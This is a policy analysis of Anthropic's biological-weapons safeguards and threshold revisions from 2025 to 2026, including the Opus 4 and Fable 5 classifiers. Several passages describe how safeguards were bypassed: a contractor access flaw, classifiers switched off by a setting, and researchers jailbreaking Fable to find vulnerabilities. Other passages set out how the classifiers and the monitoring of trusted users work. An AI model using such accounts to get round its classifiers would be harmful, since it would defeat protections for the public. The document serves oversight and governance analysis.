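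So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers' later analysis, which combined all the tasks, put the most likely benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also gave people a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks and be better at using AI.

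AI helped beginners far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the two studies suggests that Anthropic's planning trial may have overestimated the practical help Opus 4 gave. That doesn't make the May 2025 decision unreasonable. Ho and Berg, who wrote before either study came out, thought the tests showed only that the danger was plausible, but concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in acting on it.

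Amodei later described the decision more firmly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he writes that measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in some relevant areas, and that this led Anthropic to decide Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. If that figure comes from the planning trial, Amodei is treating a better plan as a better chance of success. He says only that models were probably "approaching" the point where they could take someone with a general science degree through the whole process. Anthropic kept the safeguards and applied them to later models, but the essay does not state that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

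### Safeguards with a narrow target

ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. To prevent misuse by customers, classifiers blocked requests and answers connected with the weapons that worried Anthropic most. Slower, more powerful classifiers looked for misuse afterwards. The company also paid outsiders to report ways round the system and prepared to fix any they found.

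Anthropic focused on attackers who would need detailed help over weeks or months. It did not try to block every fact that could be useful for a weapon, and some biological weapons were outside its main target. Kaplan told *TIME* that the company was not trying to block every weapon that could kill people but would probably not cause a pandemic.

There are safety reasons to be this selective. A pandemic could kill millions, and a classifier with a clear target is easier to test than one that covers most of biology. But a narrow classifier offers less protection if Anthropic has misjudged which attacks are likely. The company admitted that its protection was weaker against weapons it had not focused on and against attackers who needed only a little help.

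Anthropic also had to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Its policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company took this to mean that it had to significantly obstruct the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the requirement more strictly, but rejected any reading that would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits. It expected that a highly effective public method of bypassing the safeguards would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Outsiders might reasonably disagree about whether that is robust, but under the policy Anthropic decided how to interpret the requirement.

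Anthropic switched off the classifiers for some customers whose "legitimate business needs" required it. Staff checked that the organisation was genuine, kept its accounts secure and had followed Anthropic's rules. They continued to monitor exempt customers and could turn the classifiers back on. Anthropic's descriptions of the scheme don't give the number of exempt customers or name any.

### What the safeguards cost

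Anthropic published little about how much legitimate work it was blocking. Without the new classifiers, Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests in a test of sensitive subjects. Anthropic repeated its test of harmful requests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, but the system card doesn't give a refusal rate for harmless requests under those safeguards. The company said it had greatly reduced false positives since its early research and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

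One experiment suggests that biologists could have noticed the difference. Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist newly discovered attacks, then checked it on a set of advanced biology questions. The classifier flagged 17.9% of them before the retraining and 21.5% afterwards. The experiment tested how quickly Anthropic could respond to attacks and did not measure what customers experienced. The company thought more training on harmless biology would lower these rates. Even so, they show how hard it can be to restrict a small part of biology without flagging legitimate work in related areas.

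The cost in computing is easier to estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic called it "moderate". Amodei later wrote that in some models the classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running the model for customers, and that this cut into profits. *TIME* put Anthropic's revenue at the time of the launch at over $2 billion a year. If running its models cost half of that, and every model had classifiers, the classifiers would have cost about $50 million a year. The true figure at launch was probably much lower, because Sonnet 4 didn't have classifiers.

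The security controls also cost money, but Anthropic would have wanted many of them anyway, because they protect its most valuable property as well as the public.

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 five months before Claude for Life Sciences, so it restricted biology uses shortly before it began selling a product to biologists. A company guided only by that market would have had reason to wait, particularly when its uplift result was within the range it considered acceptable. But the restriction was narrow from the start and trusted customers could be exempted, so it left most ordinary biology and drug research open. By September 2025, Anthropic was naming Benchling and Biomni, a tool for biology research, as users of Claude.

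The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic drew the restriction narrowly with drug companies in mind, because a broad filter would also have irritated students, doctors and many other users. While the company was finishing the safeguards, Kaplan told *TIME*, "We really don't want to impact customers", a remark that covers all of these groups.

### Kaplan's argument and the sceptics' reply

Kaplan told *TIME* that if Anthropic showed it could restrain itself without hurting its business, other companies might also adopt better safety practices. Rivals are more likely to copy safeguards that customers barely notice than ones that drive customers away.

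Safety frameworks were partly meant to create this kind of incentive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes one of the original aims as creating "forcing functions" for companies to work urgently on reducing risks. A company that has promised not to release a dangerous model without safeguards will lose sales if the safeguards are late, so it has a commercial reason to build them early. Opus 4 fits this account well, because Anthropic started work on the safeguards before it was sure they were necessary and had them in place at launch.

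Sceptics can reply that restraint cost Anthropic little because it chose cheap safeguards. The company's own report partly supports this. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the released version than in its most extensive tests with human attackers, and aimed for fewer false positives. It warned that the released system might therefore be easier to get round than those tests implied. Anthropic also counted cost as a reason not to require more when it interpreted its own standard.

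But a cheaper classifier can be at least as good. In an automated test using known attacks, the version Anthropic prepared for release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. Engineers are supposed to look for the least expensive way to provide a given level of safety. The sceptics have a stronger case about what Anthropic left out, such as the less destructive weapons, because improving the same narrow filter would not cover those.

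The sceptics are also right that adopting an inexpensive safeguard is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it had to give up a large part of its business. Perrigo notes that Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no outside penalty for breaking the policy, except possible damage to its reputation. Critics told *TIME* they feared companies would drop such policies when they mattered most.

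Amodei came to a less hopeful view of voluntary restraint than Kaplan's argument implies. In the January 2026 essay, he praised other companies that had introduced classifiers but noted that some had not, and that nothing required any company to keep them. A rival could save money by removing its classifiers, but doing so would endanger everyone. Amodei concluded that no single company, including Anthropic, could solve this by example, and that it might soon be time for laws aimed specifically at biological weapons.

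## Anthropic's changes to its biological thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 against a threshold that it had written and could rewrite. Between September 2023 and July 2026, it published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds has stayed almost the same since 2024. Anthropic introduced a threshold for helping expert teams in March 2025 and has rewritten it twice, the second time in May 2026, when it raised the amount of help a model must provide to meet the threshold. The change with the widest effect came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising that it would hold back a dangerous model whatever its competitors did.

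| Version | Help to people with basic training | Help to expert teams | What followed if a model crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | No separate biological threshold, only levels for whole models | Next level not yet defined | A pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Significantly help" them create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Still being defined | ASL-3 safeguards |
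| 2.1, March 2025 | Same, now called CBRN-3 | CBRN-4: "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes | ASL-3 for CBRN-3, probably ASL-4 for CBRN-4 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Same, but ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Same help, but only with chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | "Significantly help" threat actors make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | ASL-3 protections, with anything stronger a recommendation to the industry |
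| 3.3, May 2026 | Same | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts on weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Same as 3.0 |

Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 left the biological thresholds alone.

### From levels to thresholds

The 2023 policy sorted whole models into AI Safety Levels. A model belonged in ASL-3 if, among other things, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

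Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, introduced the threshold that later became CBRN-3. It was more specific than the 2023 wording about whom a model might help and what they could do with that help. But Anthropic also gave itself more freedom in deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. It stopped specifying tests in advance because, it explained, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, its staff had to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It dropped a fixed safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

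Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how the updated policy changed the chief executive's role. One wrote in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models", since holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the first policy had not specified any test in full detail either, and that under the new one the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was safe. The reply is fair about the old policy, but the incentive remains, because a chief executive who wants to release a model can approve a weak report.

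Version 2.0 also let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users, though models on general release still had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards. Anthropic planned to judge partners by "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". Sales to biologists are an unlikely explanation for this provision, even though drug companies do well on both criteria, because Anthropic wrote it a year before Claude for Life Sciences, when none of its models needed ASL-3.

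### The promise to define the next level in time

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The promise was meant to stop the company from setting the threshold after seeing what a new model could do.

In October 2024 Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4. By March 2025 it expected its next leading model to need ASL-3, so it would soon have to keep its promise to define the next level ahead of time. Version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March, added the CBRN-4 threshold, but Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise. It said that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in levels, so defining each level ahead of time would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it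 upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 less than eight weeks after version 2.1 took effect.

This led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had dropped a commitment just before it would have had to keep it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given up the commitment, but it announced the decision before the launch. In the same update, it also set a higher threshold for CBRN weapons, arguably the most important part of the commitment. However, that threshold only described an ability, and when Opus 4 came out, the policy's entry on ASL-4 still said that details of the safeguards would come "in a future update".

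Anthropic kept a weaker deadline in the 2025 policy, under which it would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. The work had been due one level ahead, but could now be left until the last moment, when a finished model might be waiting for release and the pressure to choose manageable safeguards would be greatest. That pressure would be much the same whether the customers were biologists or programmers, and Anthropic had no product for biologists in March 2025.

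### Insiders and stolen models

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 launch, and changed a footnote about ASL-3's protection against theft. The policy already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal the model.

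Anthropic argued that CBRN-3 was about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and said that only a few employees would be able to steal a model.

The argument is reasonable about likelihood but leaves out how long the damage would last. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it could not recall a stolen model that someone had put online. The change loosened the rule, and its date suggests that Anthropic wanted a standard it could meet by launch. The change had little to do with drug companies, whose access to Claude does not depend on how well Anthropic protects its models from its own staff.

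### Version 3.0 and the promise to hold a model back

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1, and another for "novel" ones, which they call CB-2.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a poison that could kill only a few people no longer counts. This probably made little practical difference, since the ASL-3 classifiers were aimed mainly at the most destructive biological weapons from the start.

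CB-2 differed more from CBRN-4, the threshold it replaced. CBRN-4 concerned state programmes, and a model could cross it by greatly speeding up work those programmes could already do. CB-2 widened the threshold to any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team of experts, but narrowed it to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic also changed what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 policy, it could release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. It could use temporary measures while it finished those safeguards. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. Version 3.0 has no ASL-4 requirement. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses and share its most serious concerns with policymakers. The policy includes security strong enough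 to resist well-resourced attackers only in separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following.

The rewrite dropped some of Anthropic's promises, but the company still commits, whatever its competitors do, to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for CB-1, the threshold its strongest models have reached.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, careless ones may take over the field. It gave up the older commitment in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

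Anthropic also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match. The policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only in biology. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not promise one.

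Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. In 2025 it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and it put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of that rule. Under the current policy, the company discusses in regular Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It can still choose to be cautious when it is unsure, but the thresholds no longer come with a general rule requiring it to.

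Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Under the older policy, the company weighed benefits when it wrote the standards. It now also weighs them when it judges the models, so the prospect of new medicines, and of the revenue they bring, is formally part of the decision. Publishing the reasoning at least lets outsiders challenge it. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

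Anthropic is fairly open about commercial and competitive pressure. Its new policy requires it to publish a list of safety goals, partly because such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But the goals are not commitments, and the company grades its own progress.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) shares the doubts about such promises that critics had expressed to *TIME*. The original idea was to make if-then commitments, but Mowshowitz concludes that "our civilization seems to lack this technology". Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a commitment that companies can drop whenever it seems mistaken does not bind them.

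Mowshowitz thinks companies should be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would only ever write lax ones. But he thinks they should have strong evidence for loosening a rule, especially when a release is pending, and should sometimes follow a rule they have come to think is foolish, even when doing so puts them at a real disadvantage.

### What version 3.3 changed

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. It revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model previously crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to making novel weapons.

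Anthropic takes this to mean that a well-resourced team could use the model to design, test, prepare and spread a weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Well-resourced" means something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and "a small number" means perhaps hundreds.

Suppose such a team could make a terrible new weapon by itself in five years, and a model cut that to one year. The model would probably have crossed the old threshold, because its help was significant. It would not cross the new one, because the team never needed to recruit a specialist. A model that solved one hard step but left the team stuck on the next would also stay below the new threshold, although the team might get help with the rest elsewhere.

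Two other changes made the rule stricter. The old threshold covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one starts at damage comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic also now measures the model against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it can't excuse a future model by pointing out that competitors already offer the same help.

Overall, the revision loosened the rule. It now covers more weapons, but a model has to do much more towards making one to reach the threshold, and Anthropic's tests try to measure how much a model can do. Mowshowitz also reads the new version as narrower, and thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but a risky one to consider alone. An attacker might be held up by only one or two problems, and a model that solved those could be enough.

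Anthropic, however, presents the revision as a clarification and not a change of substance in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives this some support. It indicates that Anthropic was already reading the old wording as requiring something like the ability of a world-leading expert. If so, version 3.3 brought the text into line with the company's practice. But it would also mean that Anthropic had been applying a looser standard than the one it had published, which outsiders would have found harder to notice than a new version of the policy.

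### Whether it altered a determination

Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May, two days after the new wording took effect. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share a system card, came next. Anthropic found that they met CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). "Significant uplift" is very close to the February text's "significantly help". Someone applying that text literally could have concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, or at least that Anthropic couldn't rule it out. This isn't certain, because the February text also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. There is no sign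 that Anthropic found a model to be over the old threshold and then used the new wording to reverse the finding.

The practical difference at launch seems to have been small. Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds even though it had found only one crossed, and Fable 5 came out with almost all biology blocked. Mowshowitz describes the company as half moving the goalposts and half taking the problem "deadly seriously", and expects it to do both in future, rewriting a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed and acting on an obvious danger that no threshold covers.

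Still, the finding spared Anthropic some difficulties. If a model crosses CB-2, the company has to discuss in its Risk Report whether it meets its own recommendations for that threshold. These probably include protection against attackers with far more resources than those ASL-3 security is required to stop. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security is still at ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by nation states. The finding also made the extra restrictions on biology voluntary, so Anthropic could later relax some of them without breaking its policy.

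Gentic.news sees a more general bias towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. Proving that a model can substitute for one of the world's best weapons scientists would take something close to a real weapons project, which nobody should run. Without that proof, a company can always say that the evidence is insufficient. The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels that would require precautions on weaker evidence.

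Anthropic later determined that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this determination rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to show good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The review agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but considers the testing too shallow to rule out CB-2 for stronger models.

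### What the timing suggests

CB-2 matters more to drug companies than CB-1, because to guard against novel weapons Anthropic would have to extend its safeguards to the advanced design work that drug companies want from Claude. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to prefer a threshold that its models would not cross. The timing is also consistent with this motive, since version 3.3 came seven months after Claude for Life Sciences and weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Science and announced its own drug programmes.

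They fit another explanation equally well. A company has little reason to examine the exact wording of a threshold while its models are far below it. By May 2026 Anthropic's models were close, and staff who had to make a determination may have found that "significantly help" was too vague to apply. Anthropic also had a general reason to avoid trouble before launching Fable 5, a major release for all its customers, most of whom were not biologists. And it blocked nearly all biology a few weeks after revising CB-2, which would be strange if it had made the revision to please drug makers.

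Anthropic's published material on version 3.3 doesn't mention customers, revenue or drug research, and it says very little about the reasons for the changes. The changelog covers the revision of CB-2 in a single clause and cites no test result or expert advice. Anthropic gave more detail when it revised its threshold for automated AI research in July, describing the problem and explaining how the new wording dealt with it. A similar paragraph about CB-2 would have made the innocent explanation much easier to believe.

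The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board makes the final decision after consulting the Trust. The trustees therefore had a chance to object, but the changelog doesn't record what any director or trustee thought of the new wording.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. According to an article on Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both non-novel and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

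Anthropic broke the danger from novel weapons into three steps, as Mowshowitz describes. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor would try to make such a weapon, and the same range for the chance that an attempt would succeed. If one did succeed, Anthropic put the chance that someone would use the weapon or release it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. The report's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

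Mowshowitz thinks these numbers are too low, particularly for accidents, given the history of dangerous pathogens escaping from laboratories. Treating a catastrophe as a chain of unlikely steps can also understate the risk, since a model that makes success more likely may encourage more groups to try.

Anthropic's own figures imply large expected damage even from a "low" risk. The company notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. At the top of its range, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would be roughly twice that of the COVID-19 example. This estimate appears to cover the whole danger and not just Claude's contribution, but even a small share of the damage would be large compared with anything Anthropic earns from drug makers.

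The report also disclosed a serious failure in the safeguards. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, the classifiers that block biological misuse did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the classifiers, along with the logging that might have revealed the problem.

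Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers CB-1 covers. Anthropic admitted that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found a handful of conversations that could have been dual-use but no clear misuse. The search relied on one model to recognise harmful biology, so it can't fully rule out a careful attacker, although most of the conversations were too short to have been much help.

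In April 2026 Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included a version of Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

Neither failure looks like a concession to customers, and Anthropic made both public although doing so did some harm to its reputation. It also corrected its first Risk Report, from February, which had rated the biological risk "very low" without considering the contractors. It now rates the risk at that time as low. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it believe there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

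## Claude Fable 5, 2026: biology blocked at launch, then partly reopened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In August it reopened everyday medical and educational questions, and by the end of that month it had begun giving vetted scientists a less restricted version. The latest public version, 5.2, still blocks most professional biology and drug research. The block kept Anthropic's best model from drug makers the company wanted as customers, so it is better evidence of restraint than the narrow safeguards on Opus 4. But the block also let Anthropic sell the model to everyone else without waiting for more precise safeguards. The company has said it wants to reopen biology for professionals.

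### The release in June

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went only to a small group of trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing. Through that project, Anthropic gives security specialists its strongest models to help them strengthen their defences.

Anthropic added new classifiers to Fable 5 for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival AI systems. It also kept the narrower ASL-3 classifiers it had used since Opus 4. When a new classifier flagged a biology question, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answered instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards, according to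 Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy did not clearly require such a broad block on biology, because the company had judged the model to be below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In the system card, though, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.

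Two of the automated tests for CB-2 show how hard it is to separate this danger from medicine. One involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. The other tested whether the model could predict how well altered shells of a virus called AAV would package genetic material. AAV is harmless, and companies use it to carry gene therapies into patients' cells. The ability that worries Anthropic in this test is therefore also useful to a gene therapy company.

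Later in June both models became unavailable because of a cybersecurity problem. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other models could find the same vulnerability. Mythos 5 came under US export controls until the government approved its return to a group of American organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 was back by early July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). So before Anthropic reopened any biology, it had learned that a weakness in its safeguards could shut it out of its whole market, which gave it a commercial reason to be careful.

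### What users complained about

Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research. The trade publication pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that it would hand many biology and chemistry questions to an older model. By August the excessive blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic said it had known the block would frustrate legitimate users, but had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

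The block could also affect people who had not asked about anything dangerous. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A student could ask an innocent question and be moved from Fable to a weaker model because of a paragraph in an attached paper. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again.

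Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before Fable has written anything, and charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker may need many attempts to find a wording that works. It also says that, as of September, false positives were rarer in biology than in the categories it doesn't charge for, but it doesn't give the rates on the help page.

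### The boundary and the safety margin

Anthropic explains the biology classifier with a diagram that orders requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Dual-use requests are just to the left of the clearly harmful ones, and to their left is a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that Anthropic blocks anyway. Every request to the right of the classifier's boundary line goes to the weaker model. The line was far to the left in June, and Anthropic moved it to the right in August.

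The margin allows for classifier errors. In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful), dual-use research starts at 60, and scores can be wrong by up to 20 points. Anthropic has not published a scale like this. If the boundary were at 60, a dual-use request that should score 62 might score 45 and get through. A boundary at 40 would catch it, but would also catch a great many harmless requests.

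If retraining reduced the largest error to 5 points, Anthropic could move the boundary to 55 without missing any more dual-use requests. But if it moved the boundary without making the classifier more accurate, some dangerous requests would get through. Users would notice fewer interruptions in both cases.

Anthropic says the classifier became more accurate. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to block and what to allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier on them. They then checked that it still reacted to harmful requests and to dual-use research.

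The new classifier went live on Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August, and customers using Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get it later. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical work. It still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of drugs and other molecules. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

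This division makes sense if the main worry is a skilled attacker, who can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research much more easily than as a patient's question about cholesterol. A classifier that allowed ordinary research would have to distinguish disguised requests from real ones, while one that blocks most research can stop them without making that distinction. This also explains why legitimate scientists have had to wait longest, since an attacker would imitate their work.

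### What the 85% figure leaves out

Anthropic reported that the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. That is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests.

Suppose people send Fable 10,000 biology requests in a day, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 would help someone make a weapon. The table compares the June classifier with two possible versions of the August one. All the figures are invented.

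| | June | August, if the classifier is as good at catching harm | August, if it is worse at catching harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fallbacks | 8,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Harmless requests flagged (false positives) | 7,901 | 1,101 | 1,140 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Harmful requests missed (false negatives) | 1 | 1 | 40 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both August columns, but in the last column the classifier misses 40 harmful requests a day instead of one. Counting only false positives wouldn't reveal the difference either, because they drop by about 86% in both. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in reality than one in a hundred, so a change in how many the classifier catches would affect total fallbacks even less.

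Anthropic did not publish a false-negative rate with the update. It wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 85%. In 2025, Anthropic had published the share of known attacks that its ASL-3 classifiers blocked. Outsiders could have judged the safety of the update much better with a similar figure for the old and new Fable classifiers, and a single percentage seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

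Anthropic also described the 85% figure in two different ways. In August it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* used it for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a much narrower category. A patient asking about test results may have seen nearly all the interruptions disappear, while a scientist asking about harmless but advanced work may have seen little change.

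### Fable 5.1 and the first vetted scientists

Biologists still couldn't use Fable for their main work when Anthropic launched a cheap subscription for scientists on 27 August, with 10,000 one-year places that were either free or $15 a month. Anthropic warned that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now. It also announced that it was setting up an access programme with the US government for life-science professionals, and that the first participants had joined.

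Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. To assess how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests, had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and held an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next threshold, and kept its restrictions on research biology.

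The access programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, is for professionals whose work the biology safeguards obstruct. Both individuals and organisations have to pass vetting. Participants get Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research and development, but restrictions in other areas, such as cybersecurity, still apply. The programme also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which have biology safeguards too, although narrower ones than Fable's.

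The US government helped develop the programme and enrol the first participants. In September only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to bring in more organisations in the US and abroad. Anthropic's August and September announcements don't identify the government agency or specify whether officials can reject an applicant. If they can, the programme has an outside check that Anthropic's exemptions for trusted customers lacked in 2025. But a government may also want its own country's drug industry to have the best models first, so its approval doesn't show that wider access is safe.

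### How Anthropic monitors the scientists it trusts

Once Anthropic lets scientists ask about dual-use research, the content of a single request is a much weaker warning sign. A question about making a virus infect cells more efficiently might be routine at a gene therapy company. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on knowing who its customers are and watching for suspicious patterns in their use over time.

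By default, customers who use Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Drug companies may dislike this more than most customers do, because their conversations with the model could include the structures of drugs they have not yet patented, and Anthropic now develops drugs too.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began to introduce in stages in the autumn. It stores the records on cloud systems that the customer controls and checks them there automatically. If a person needs to look at something, the customer's staff do so by default, not Anthropic's. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in healthcare, finance and other industries.

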